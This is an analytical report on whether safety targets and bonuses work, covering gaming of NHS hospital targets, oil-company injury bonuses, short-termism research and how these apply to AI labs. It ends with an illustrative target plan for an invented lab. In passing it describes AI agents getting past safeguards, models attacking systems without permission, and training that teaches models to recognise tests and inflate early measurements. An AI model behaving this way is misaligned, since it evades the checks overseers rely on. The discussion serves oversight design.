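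The target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by about an hour for those whom staff hurried through in under four hours. It also led doctors to order more tests for these patients and admit about 12 percent more of them to a ward. Most of the extra admissions seem to have been placeholders, since the patients received little care on the ward, but hospitals still billed the government for them, and costs rose by about 5 percent.

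Deaths within 30 days also fell by 14 percent among the affected patients, or about four per thousand. A year after the visit, the difference had shrunk to 3 percent. If the benefit lasted only one year, the policy cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, which is near the upper end of what the NHS usually considers worth paying.

This result depends on the assumption that the patients doctors hurried through were similar to those they left waiting. If doctors had hurried the healthiest patients, deaths would have seemed to fall even if nobody benefited. The two groups were close in age and predicted risk of dying. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, so any resulting bias would make the estimated benefit too small.

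Shorter waits seem to have saved more lives than the extra admissions did. The target cut waits most for patients with the most serious diagnoses, and deaths also fell most among them, although doctors didn't admit disproportionately more of them. When the wards were full, the target led to fewer extra admissions but reduced deaths about as much as at other times. A later study of more than 5 million patients in England fits this explanation. It found one additional death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours to be admitted, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk*.

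### How hospitals gamed the targets

Some hospitals and ambulance services met their targets dishonestly. Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found signs of altered response times at a third of ambulance services. The number of ambulances arriving normally falls gradually with each minute after a call. At these services it jumped at exactly eight minutes, which suggests that staff had rewritten slightly longer times to meet the target. Each service also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls classified this way ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

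To meet a target of seeing patients within four hours, some emergency departments kept them in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, which could leave no ambulance free for the next emergency. Some brought in more staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Another target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency patient they admitted, so some put wheeled trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

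In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying records. It canceled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Paying for measured work creates this danger when the same doctors also have unmeasured work to do.

It is hard to tell how common such behavior was, since nobody checked the data systematically. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers preferred not to look, because ministers also wanted good results to announce. In 2002 auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital organizations and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations had gamed a target. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients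 had left within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had.

Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody could say how much of the improvement was real, but later evidence on deaths is a strong reason to think much of it was. Hospitals can't easily alter national death records the way they can alter a patient's departure time. Gruber and colleagues also looked for suspicious patterns in the recorded times and estimated that hospitals had miscoded less than 1 percent of them. For planned operations, Propper and colleagues got almost the same result from the official waiting lists as from hospital discharge records, which the government didn't use to judge managers.

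The hospital targets may still have done harm in places without a target, such as the eye clinic, but they probably did more good than harm, at least in emergency departments. Long waits were common and dangerous there, and most managers had been doing little about them. Those managers resemble the neglectful leader in the earlier example, who has little good unmeasured work for a target to displace.

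Bevan and Hood also raise the possibility that a target may change what kind of manager someone is. An honest manager who sees others keep their jobs by adjusting the figures may start doing the same. If so, a board should audit the results from the first year, even if it trusts the leader. Bevan and Hood recommend regular data audits, checks at unannounced times and visits in person, because staff will often tell an inspector what they are unhappy about.

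### Transocean's safety bonuses

A shorter wait is good for patients in itself, so a hospital that meets its target has usually helped them. Oil companies have had more trouble finding a number that measures safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. Nine of the dead worked for Transocean, which owned the rig. In April 2011 Transocean told its shareholders that, by its statistics, 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history".

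Gilbert and Tracy reported in *"2010 Safest Year In Company History" Says Transocean* (2011) that Transocean's executives received two-thirds of their target safety bonuses. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) reports that the chief executive, Steve Newman, received a total cash bonus of $374,062. Safety made up 25 percent of the target bonus, and the total payout was 44.8 percent of the target, so about $139,000 of his bonus was for safety. After public criticism, the executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, according to Dittrick in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

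Transocean's safety statistics included the deaths, although Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, wrote that they ignored them. A death counted the same as any injury that needed more than minor first aid. Transocean (2011) explained the formula in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Half of the safety bonus depended on the number of recordable incidents, meaning deaths, injuries and illnesses, for every 200,000 hours that employees worked. The target was 0.73 and the result was 0.74, which earned about 97 percent of the target amount on the company's payment scale. The other half depended on how severe incidents could have been. The total came to two-thirds of the target amount, so this half must have paid only about 37 percent.

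Suppose, for illustration, that Transocean's employees worked 40 million hours that year. A rate of 0.74 would then mean 148 incidents, including the nine employee deaths on the Deepwater Horizon. Without those nine, the rate would have been about 0.70, and this half of the safety bonus would have paid about 124 percent of its target. Newman would have received roughly $29,000 more, which is much less than the $200,000 salary raise his board gave him in February 2011.

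The board's compensation committee didn't have to follow the formula. The SEC asked why it had withheld bonuses over deaths in 2008 and 2009 but paid them for 2010. A committee that can overrule a bad measure may still choose not to, especially when it is grateful to executives for getting the company through a crisis. This committee noted that the executives' efforts had preserved the company's financial flexibility.

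### Why injury rates didn't measure the risk of an explosion

BP, the oil company that had hired the Deepwater Horizon, had received a clear warning five years earlier that a low injury rate does not rule out a major accident. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180, even though the site's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its US refineries were safe from major accidents.

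The two kinds of accident have different causes. Most injuries at a refinery are falls, cuts and strains, and a manager can prevent many of them with handrails, gloves and reminders to be careful. The explosion happened because operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting it. They were relying on a faulty gauge, an alarm didn't sound, and the liquid escaped through an outdated vent near trailers full of workers. A manager with a bonus for fewer injuries might have spent money on preventing falls when the site needed it for gauges and alarms.

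Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. Disasters are a poor measure of it because most refineries never have one, but smaller failures happen often enough to count. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found at least eight earlier releases of flammable vapor from the same vent system over about ten years. But the injury rate was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004.

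The Baker panel recommended that BP track a combination of leading indicators, such as overdue equipment inspections, and lagging ones, such as leaks that have already happened. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, published a standard with four levels:

1. Leaks with serious consequences, such as a death or a large fire.
2. Smaller leaks.
3. Occasions when a safety system had to act, or when equipment went beyond its safe limits, without a significant leak.
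4. Signs of poor discipline, such as late inspections and incomplete training.

The lower levels provide more data because events at those levels are common, but they are easier to game. For example, a manager can finish every inspection on time by doing them badly. Using several levels together helps, because people will question a site that reports perfect inspections but a growing number of small leaks.

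After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP announced that safety alone would determine its operating staff's performance bonuses for the last quarter of 2010. Three months is long enough to find overdue inspections, but explosions are far too rare for a three-month count to show whether a company has become safer.

### Microsoft and Boeing

Microsoft made the best-known attempt to pay technology executives for safety. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's systems and read the emails of senior US officials, and in April 2024 a government review blamed the company's poor security. A month later, Microsoft announced that it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security. Their annual bonus had two parts, one based on financial results and the other on individual performance. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that progress in security would determine one-third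 of the individual part.

According to the company's 2024 proxy statement, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board in the first year to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. The reduction was much larger than any sum Transocean's executives had at stake. But his total pay rose by 63 percent to $79.1 million, because most of it was stock. The one-third rule started the following year, when his pay rose again, to $96.5 million.

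It is hard to tell whether the rule made Microsoft's customers safer. In July 2025 hackers used flaws in its SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organizations, but engineers may have introduced those flaws years before anyone's bonus depended on security. Microsoft also assigned thousands of engineers to security work at about the time it changed executives' pay. The pay rule may have helped keep them there when other projects needed people, though the company might well have kept them there anyway.

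Boeing gave safety much more weight in employee bonuses after a panel blew out of the side of one of its 737 MAX aircraft in flight in January 2024. Until then, financial results had determined 75 percent of its employees' annual bonuses, and operational goals, including safety and quality, had determined the other 25 percent. That March, Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60 percent for staff in its commercial aircraft business. Dave Calhoun, the chief executive, had already declined his bonus for 2023, but his pay for that year still came to nearly $33 million, mostly in stock.

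Boeing's new bonus plan isn't a clean test either. The US aviation regulator capped production of the 737 MAX and sent more inspectors into the factories, so any improvement could be due to those measures. Both companies also acted after public failures, and a more normal year is likely to follow a bad one whatever the board does. A board that introduces a safety bonus right after an accident will therefore probably overestimate how well it works.

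### Studies of many companies

Large samples avoid some of these problems. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen and colleagues, 2023) examined thousands of listed companies in 21 countries. ESG (environmental, social and governance) goals range from carbon emissions to workplace safety. The share of companies that linked executive pay to such goals rose from 1 percent in 2011 to 38 percent in 2021. Companies that did this tended to improve on some of these goals afterwards, but not in financial performance.

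This is weaker evidence than the comparison between England and Scotland, because companies chose whether to adopt these bonuses. A board that has already decided to cut emissions may add a bonus for doing so, and emissions would then fall even without the bonus. Some of the improvement was in ESG ratings, which depend partly on what a company discloses.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, argue that bonuses tied to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals may serve executives more than anyone else. Just over half of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of the largest US companies, used ESG goals in their pay plans. Most of these plans covered only a few narrow aspects of what employees, customers or neighbors care about. In nearly all cases, the company disclosed too little for an outsider to judge whether the goal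 was demanding or whether the executive had met it. Such a bonus can become extra pay. The criticism applies most strongly to vague goals that a board scores at its own discretion, and much less to a target with a published pass mark and an outside checker.

Christensen and colleagues (2017) examined a US law that made listed companies report their mines' safety records in their financial filings. These records were already public on a government website. Yet injuries fell by 13 percent, safety citations by 11 percent, and productivity by about 1 percent, compared with mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports. The law imposed no fine for a bad record and didn't change anyone's bonus. Managers apparently worked harder on safety because investors would see the records alongside the company's profits. The result is encouraging for a board that wants to publish an AI company's safety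 results.

The other study shows how financial targets can damage safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher at US companies that only just met or beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. At the companies that barely met their forecasts, employees had heavier workloads and managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include safety training and maintenance. A lab leader who needs a launch to meet a quarterly revenue forecast is in a similar position to those managers.

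### Which of these conditions hold at an AI company

The hospital targets had several advantages that oil companies lacked, and an AI company has only some of them.

| Condition | English hospitals | Oil companies | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm happens often enough to count | Yes, with millions of visits a year | Yes for injuries, no for explosions | Yes for jailbreaks and small failures, no for catastrophes |
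| Someone outside counts it | Deaths yes, waiting times only in spot checks | Mostly no | Mostly no, though METR could do so at Anthropic |
| Someone can dismiss the manager | Yes | Yes | Yes for most executives, hardly for founders |
| Many similar organizations to compare | Over 150 | Dozens of refineries | A handful |

An AI company could easily choose the wrong frequent events to count. Offensive answers and invented facts are its equivalent of slips and falls. They annoy customers, but a lab can reduce them without making an AI agent any less likely to attack someone's computer network. The equivalent of a vapor leak would be an agent that gets past one safeguard before another stops it. As at a refinery, a board that counts such events would also need to know how many hours the agents worked, because a lab that runs twice as many agents will normally see more incidents.

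An independent count of harm from AI is possible but would take some effort, because there are no records like the death records that the hospital researchers used, which hospitals didn't control. Some of what a board would want to count happens entirely inside the company and is recorded in logs that only its staff and a few evaluators can read. A lab that reports its own near misses also has a reason to overlook some of them, the same reason ambulance services had for rewriting arrival times, so random checks could be used here too.

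The small number of AI companies makes it harder to set a target at the right level. The NHS could see that some hospitals already had short waits, so the others couldn't easily claim that a target was impossible. If only three or four companies train the most capable models, and none of them publishes its repair times, a board can't easily tell whether 30 days to fix a failure is demanding or generous. Companies could solve this by giving an outside evaluator their figures in confidence and publishing only the average.

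The comparison with hospital managers fails most clearly for founders, who are much harder to dismiss if they control the votes or their employees would revolt. An English hospital manager was an employee with a career to protect, and the government could replace one without upsetting the other hospitals. The hospital evidence applies better to the executives below the founder, such as the heads of security, research and product. They control much of the work that a safety target would cover, and a chief executive or a board can replace them. A founder who refuses to risk their own job could still agree to treat these executives the way the NHS treated its managers, but the executives would need enough staff and computing power to have a fair chance of meeting the target.

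## Whether short-term targets shorten safety research

English hospital managers mostly had to do familiar things sooner, and a year was long enough to judge them. Much AI safety research is a search for methods that don't exist yet, such as a way for people to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Researchers may work on such an idea for years before anyone can tell whether it is any good. A leader who has to show a safety result by the end of the year has a reason to move them to quicker projects.

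### Why managers sacrifice the future

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows that managers may sacrifice future earnings to raise current ones even when investors aren't fooled. In Stein's model, investors use a company's current earnings to predict its later ones. A manager can therefore raise the share price by boosting this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by cutting back on customer service. Investors can't see how much a company does this, so they subtract the amount they expect, and the share price is right on average. But if one manager stopped, investors would still subtract that amount and undervalue the company. So every manager continues, though shareholders would be better off if all managers stopped.

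The sacrifice can be large even if the manager plans to sell only a few shares. Suppose that investors want a 10 percent return, that the manager will sell a tenth of their shares this year, and that each extra dollar of earnings leads investors to expect 20 cents more in every future year. That dollar adds $2 to the company's market value. Stein's formula implies that the manager will give up as much as $1.47 next year for one more dollar of earnings today. A manager who didn't plan to sell would give up at most $1.10. The manager who plans to sell therefore turns down any hidden investment that returns less than 47 percent.

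In Stein's model, a manager gains nothing by cutting investments that outsiders can see and value, so cuts are more likely to fall on spending that looks like an ordinary running cost than on a new factory. At an AI lab, outsiders can count published evaluations but can't see when a researcher has dropped a hard problem to write one.

Stein expects less of this pressure at start-ups, because investors can learn little about a start-up's future from its current earnings. AI labs may have escaped some of the pressure for the same reason, but they will probably feel more of it as their businesses mature.

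### A two-year example

Impatience does the most damage when people have to try something new to learn whether it works, as when a safety team can choose between a known method and a new one.

| Method | Chance of success in year 1 | Year 2, if year 1 succeeded | Year 2, if year 1 failed | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| New | 40% | 90% | 50%, by returning to the known method | 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.3 = 1.06 |

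These figures would fit a new method that has a four in nine chance of working 90 percent of the time and otherwise never works. One success proves that the method can work. If the first try fails, the chance that it can work drops to about 7 percent, so the team sensibly goes back to what it knows.

A leader with a one-year target will choose the known method because it has a 50 percent chance of success this year, compared with 40 percent for the new one. A leader who values both years equally will choose the new method, but one who values a success next year less than 62.5 percent as much as a success this year will choose the known one. The new method also becomes less attractive if the board dismisses leaders after a bad first year. The leader can then expect 0.76 successes from the new method while still in the job and 0.75 from the known one, so a little extra effort or worry would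 be enough to tip the choice toward the known method.

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) works out how to pay someone in this position. The best contract for exploring a new method pays nothing for success in the first year alone, because that outcome is more likely with the known method. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure. In the example, two successes in a row are 1.44 times as likely with the new method as with the known one (0.36 against 0.25), so they are good evidence that the team explored. An early failure is only 1.2 times as likely with the new method, so it is weaker evidence. For more radical ideas, an early failure can be the better evidence, so the best contract may pay for it.

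A series of one-year contracts can't do this as well. If the principal pays for success in the first year, the agent prefers the known method, and if the principal pays for failure, the agent may do nothing. Manso proves that when exploring takes the agent enough effort, no series of short contracts will get the agent to explore. But he also proves that short contracts work as well as long ones for repeating a known method. So one-year targets for fixing known security holes or running standard evaluations shouldn't make that work worse. They do harm when a board applies them to exploration, or when the leader meets them by taking people away from exploration.

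He finds that generous severance and job security can encourage exploration, because people who fear dismissal stick to what they know. That is awkward for a board that wants to hold a leader to account. It also makes the Amodeis' severance terms look better than they did as a response to a missed safety target. However, a secure leader may explore risky products instead of safety methods. A board could give these protections to its long-term researchers and keep the leader's job conditional.

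### What happened in companies

Many finance executives admit to short-termism. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed about 400 senior finance executives in the US. If their company was about to miss an earnings target, 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Only 8 percent said they would change their accounting assumptions. Among executives at technology companies, 90 percent would cut such spending and 72 percent would delay a project.

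Only about a tenth of the executives approached for the survey took part, and their answers may not match what they actually do. Executives at private companies gave much the same answers as those at listed ones, so the stock market can't be the whole explanation for the wish to hit earnings targets. Bonuses don't seem to be the whole explanation either, since the executives were split on whether they play a part, while more than three-quarters agreed that managers' concern for their reputation does. A public safety target may therefore create short-term pressure even if no pay depends on it.

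*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) compares the amount of chief executives' stock that vests with changes in their companies' investment. Executives tend to sell some stock when it vests, so they have a reason to want a high price in that quarter. Boards usually set vesting dates years ahead, so a sudden lack of good projects is unlikely to explain both the vesting and any cut in investment. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, the yearly growth of investment in research and equipment was lower by 0.2 percent of the company's assets, or about 11 percent of the average investment rate.

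They also describe a study by Ladika and Sautner, who used a change in US accounting rules that led some companies to let executives' options vest early. Investment fell at those companies too. The two studies agree despite using different methods, which makes the finding more credible.

Neither result proves that the cuts were bad for the companies. Some chief executives invest too much, and a little attention to the share price might restrain them. Edmans and colleagues found no sign that companies became more efficient in other ways in the same quarters, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Edmans (2019) concedes in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is hard to show that such actions erode long-term value. Flammer and Bansal's study of shareholder votes on proposals to reward executives for long-term results is more encouraging for boards.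 Long-run performance improved at companies where such a proposal narrowly passed, compared with those where it narrowly failed.

### Research after a stock listing

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, too recently for anyone to see an effect on its research. The best study of how listing usually affects research is Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), which compared US companies that completed a planned listing with companies that filed for one and withdrew. Because the two groups might differ anyway, Bernstein used swings in the Nasdaq index just after a company filed, which affect whether it goes ahead but should otherwise have little effect on its research.

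After going public, companies produced about as many patents as before, but later inventors cited each patent roughly 40 percent less than they would have if the company had stayed private. Many of the best inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new people and buying inventions. Anthropic's safety researchers have also just received stock they can eventually sell, so its board should probably worry about departures as much as about deadlines.

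Acharya and Xu (2017) found something closer to the opposite. In industries where companies depend heavily on outside money, listed companies had more and better patents than similar private companies. In other industries, listing made little difference. Frontier labs need enormous amounts of outside money, so this result may be the more relevant of the two. But a lab's leader decides how that money is spent, and neither study looks at safety research separately.

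Impatient shareholders don't always want short projects, either. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that traders can profit before an investment pays off, because the share price rises as soon as other investors recognize its value. This works only for investments that outsiders can see and understand. Labs therefore have a reason to describe their long-range safety research in public, though investors may not put much value on research that mostly protects other people.

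### What happened in science

Medical research is a closer comparison to a safety team. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and usually renews their first term even if early results are poor. The National Institutes of Health mostly funds specific projects for three to five years and is less forgiving at renewal. The study matched 73 Hughes scientists with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes.

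The Hughes scientists published 96 percent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect more of both from people who explore. But Hughes picks its scientists for their promise and gives them generous funding as well as time, so the difference can't all be credited to the longer horizon.

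Experiments avoid the problem of selection. Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could keep to a strategy that worked fairly well or try other locations, recipes and prices. Some were paid a fixed wage, some a share of their profits in every round, and some a share of their profits in only the last ten rounds. The third group explored more and did best. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 60 percent of people with a fixed wage ended up in the best location, compared with 40 percent of those paid a share of profits in every round. The task was short and simple, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

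Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) looked for research that wasn't being done. A company testing a cancer drug usually has to wait to see whether patients live longer, which takes much more time if the cancer is at an early stage. They counted about 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread, most of whom would die within five years, and about 6,000 for patients whose cancer hadn't. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of this neglect of slow research.

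Patents, as well as impatience, help explain that gap. A drug's patent normally starts running before the trials end, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales. Safety research has a similar problem, because a method that takes three years to develop may suit a kind of model that nobody uses by then.

### What safety researchers at AI labs work on

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

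| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Understanding what happens inside models | 24% |
| Reliability on unusual inputs | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% |
| Models' tendency to seek power | 4% |
| Honesty | 4% |
| Systems that are safe by design | 3% |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1% |
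| Risks from many AI systems interacting | 0% |
| Controlling models that nobody trusts | 0% |

The largest topic, training on human feedback, was also among the most useful commercially because it makes chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected three topics to stay neglected without outside funding because companies had little to gain from them: safety by design, interactions between AI systems, and deliberately misaligned models.

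Still, the companies did some long-term work. Nearly a quarter of the papers were on understanding what happens inside models, which had few commercial uses at the time. The feedback category also included long-term ideas, such as having two AI systems debate each other so that a person can judge answers they couldn't have checked alone. The count leaves out unpublished work, and it measures the number of papers rather than the staff and computing power behind them.

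Some of the gaps have narrowed since. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The labs also now work on controlling models they don't fully trust. OpenAI, for example, has a system for monitoring its own AI agents. This work became useful to the companies once they had thousands of agents writing code and running experiments. Commercial need explains it well, and no safety target was necessary to start it, but not every neglected topic will become useful in time.

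### Why OpenAI closed its long-range teams

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted ten months of its planned four years, is the best-known case of a lab giving up on long-range safety work. A short-term safety target can't have displaced that work, because the team had none and nobody has described one elsewhere in the company that took resources from the team. CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* reports that Leike, one of the team's two leaders, blamed the company's focus on products when he resigned.

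There were other reasons. Ilya Sutskever, the other leader, had voted to fire Sam Altman six months before leaving. A team that loses both leaders in a week might not survive at any company. Moving the work into other groups could also have been a sensible way to get safety methods into real models, though it makes a long project easier to interrupt.

Two later closures are harder to interpret because neither team was mainly a research laboratory. They are better evidence of how long such teams last than of what happens to experiments. In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led it, said he was leaving partly to publish more freely. In February 2026 the company disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist.

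Commercial pressure explains the Superalignment case better than safety targets do, although much of the evidence comes from people who left unhappy. But that pressure often reaches a leader as a short-term target, such as a launch date, so a lab without safety targets can still focus too much on the short term. An early check on how much computing power the team was getting might have protected its four-year plan.

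Anthropic's retired alignment goal comes closer to what critics fear, because the work that was hardest to judge lost its deadline. That doesn't necessarily mean the work lost researchers. If Manso is right, exploratory alignment work could even benefit from this, as long as Anthropic keeps funding it and doesn't move its people to the goals that still have dates.

### If there isn't much time

A long project is worth less if powerful AI arrives before it finishes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that AI reaches a point after which new safety research comes too late. A one-year project then has an 80 percent chance of finishing in time, and a five-year project only about 33 percent. The five-year project must be about 2.4 times as valuable to be worth the same effort. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, it must be only about 1.2 times as valuable.

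By the same reasoning, the new method in the two-year example remains the better choice as long as the chance that the second year comes too late is below 37.5 percent. So someone who thinks AI will probably transform the world next year should worry little about one-year targets, while someone who expects it in ten years should worry a lot. Few people can be confident about the timing, which is a reason to fund both short and long projects. Long projects also often produce something useful before they end.

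AI could also make safety research much faster. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an AI agent that, with little human help, reduces problems such as sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A larger test came from Anthropic's fellowship program in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks.

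For each failure, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the score with the others. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. Chen and colleagues then tried the best methods on larger models and on a benchmark the AI researchers hadn't known about.

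Anthropic reports that the methods worked on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. People also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and on those the AI researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

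The comparison with people wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues admit. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing a score, whereas the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of the methods may also have harmed the models in a way that the study's safeguard missed. The trained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the safeguard because, with so few test questions, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

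A more practical test used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated behavior audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. If results like this hold up, a lab could do in days some of the work that a one-year target would cover.

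Short-term targets could still do harm, because the study covered only failures that somebody already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to test. Anthropic has also tried automating less clearly defined research. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude looked for ways to supervise models that are smarter than their supervisors, but the researchers still needed to give Claude a score to improve.

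If AI can do the quick, measurable work for $4 an hour, people are most useful on the problems it can't yet measure. A target that pushes human researchers toward benchmark scores would waste more of their time than it did a few years ago. A board could instead assign the benchmark targets to AI systems and ask people to look for failures that no benchmark measures.

### Protected budgets

The simplest way to protect long research is to give it money, staff and computing power that the chief executive can't take back halfway through. A board might reserve 40 researchers and 3 percent of research computing power for two years, and require a vote of its safety committee to reassign any of them. Two years is short by the standards of the Howard Hughes institute but long for a lab that releases several models a year. The researchers wouldn't lose their funding over one bad result, but they would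 still report on their progress, since Manso finds that timely feedback helps people explore.

A board that sets aside a budget for long-range research can later break its promise and spend the money on something else, and a leader can technically comply by calling ordinary product work "long-range". A protected budget also can't stop researchers from leaving, as the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

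The extra flops among the Hughes scientists suggest that some of the money will be wasted. An outside review at the end of each term would let the board close a project that has taught nobody anything. But if the reviewers start counting papers, the researchers will go back to short projects.

### Milestones that reward a useful failure

A board can also set a short deadline for learning something. In the two-year example, the first-year target would be "Find out whether the new method works" instead of "Succeed". The team would meet this target either way, because the chance that the method is good would move from 44 percent to 100 percent after a success or about 7 percent after a failure. A failure would still be valuable, since other researchers could stop trying the same thing.

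The danger of giving credit for failed research is that a team that does nothing also fails. Chen and colleagues' experiment has a good safeguard against this, though it was designed for AI models doing research. Each model had to write a short paper on its method before training began, and nobody could change the paper after seeing the result. A second model checked that the code matched the description. A human team could similarly give an outside reviewer a plan that states what it will test and which result would show that the idea is wrong.

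Even then, a team can choose an experiment whose result everyone can already predict. The reviewer could ask a few researchers beforehand how likely the experiment is to succeed. If they all answer 95 percent, a success will teach them very little. This check works for experiments that take a few months, but some of the most important questions don't divide into pieces that small. A researcher trying to work out what it would mean for a model to have a goal may have no experiment to propose for a year.

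### Early signs of long-run results

A third remedy is to find early measurements that predict later results. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang call their version a surrogate index, and it combines several early measurements into one prediction. A lab that wanted to know whether a new training method prevents serious misbehavior could use it like this:

1. For past models, collect the test results from before release and the number of serious incidents in the following year.
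2. Estimate which combination of test results best predicts the incidents.
3. Train new models with and without the method, test both, and use the estimate from step 2 to predict the difference in incidents.

Athey and colleagues tried the technique on a job-training program in Riverside, California. Using only the first year and a half of data, they produced an estimate close to the program's actual effect on employment over nine years. In cancer drug development, such measures seem to encourage research that would otherwise take a long time to show results. Regulators have long accepted early measures such as blood counts in blood cancer trials, and Budish and colleagues found little sign that companies avoided the blood cancer patients who live longest.

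The prediction is reliable only if the method affects incidents entirely through the things the tests measure. Doctors once expected two drugs to save lives because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict death after a heart attack. But in a trial around 1990, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A training method that taught models to recognize tests could mislead a lab in the same way, by improving every early measurement without reducing incidents.

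In September 2026 Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models and said that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for the behavior, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by attacking systems it doesn't have permission to attack. These tests will help with the next incident of the same kind, but they aren't evidence that the audits would detect a different kind.

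A surrogate index for AI safety would also rest on very little data. A lab may have released only ten or twenty comparable models, and the relation between tests and incidents could change as models become more capable. There is no long-run result to check the index against for catastrophes. A board can still start collecting the data it would need by keeping every pre-release test result, including the embarrassing ones, and having someone outside the company compare them a year later with what the model did.

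## A worked one-year plan for a lab's leaders

Larkfield is an invented AI company, and all its figures are illustrative. It has 2,000 employees and plans to release its next major model on 1 October. Its founder is the chief executive and owns shares worth $10 billion. The heads of research, security, product and engineering report to the founder. Three directors who own no Larkfield stock form a safety committee, which hires the outside checkers with its own budget.

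Each of the four executives can earn up to $3 million in stock for the year, and the board can cancel that stock during the following three years. The founder gets no bonus. The committee may excuse one missed target a year if it publishes its reasons.

| Target and measure | Due | Checker | Consequence | Likeliest way to game it | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside risk report listing tests, hours, access and gaps | Two weeks before each major release | Committee, against a written list | No release until it arrives; committee publishes a summary | Give evaluators too little access | Report lists every refused request |
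| Serious known failures stay open 30 days on average, and none longer than 60 | End of each quarter | Outside testers | $250,000 per executive each quarter | Block only the reported example | Testers try variations on ten random fixes a quarter |
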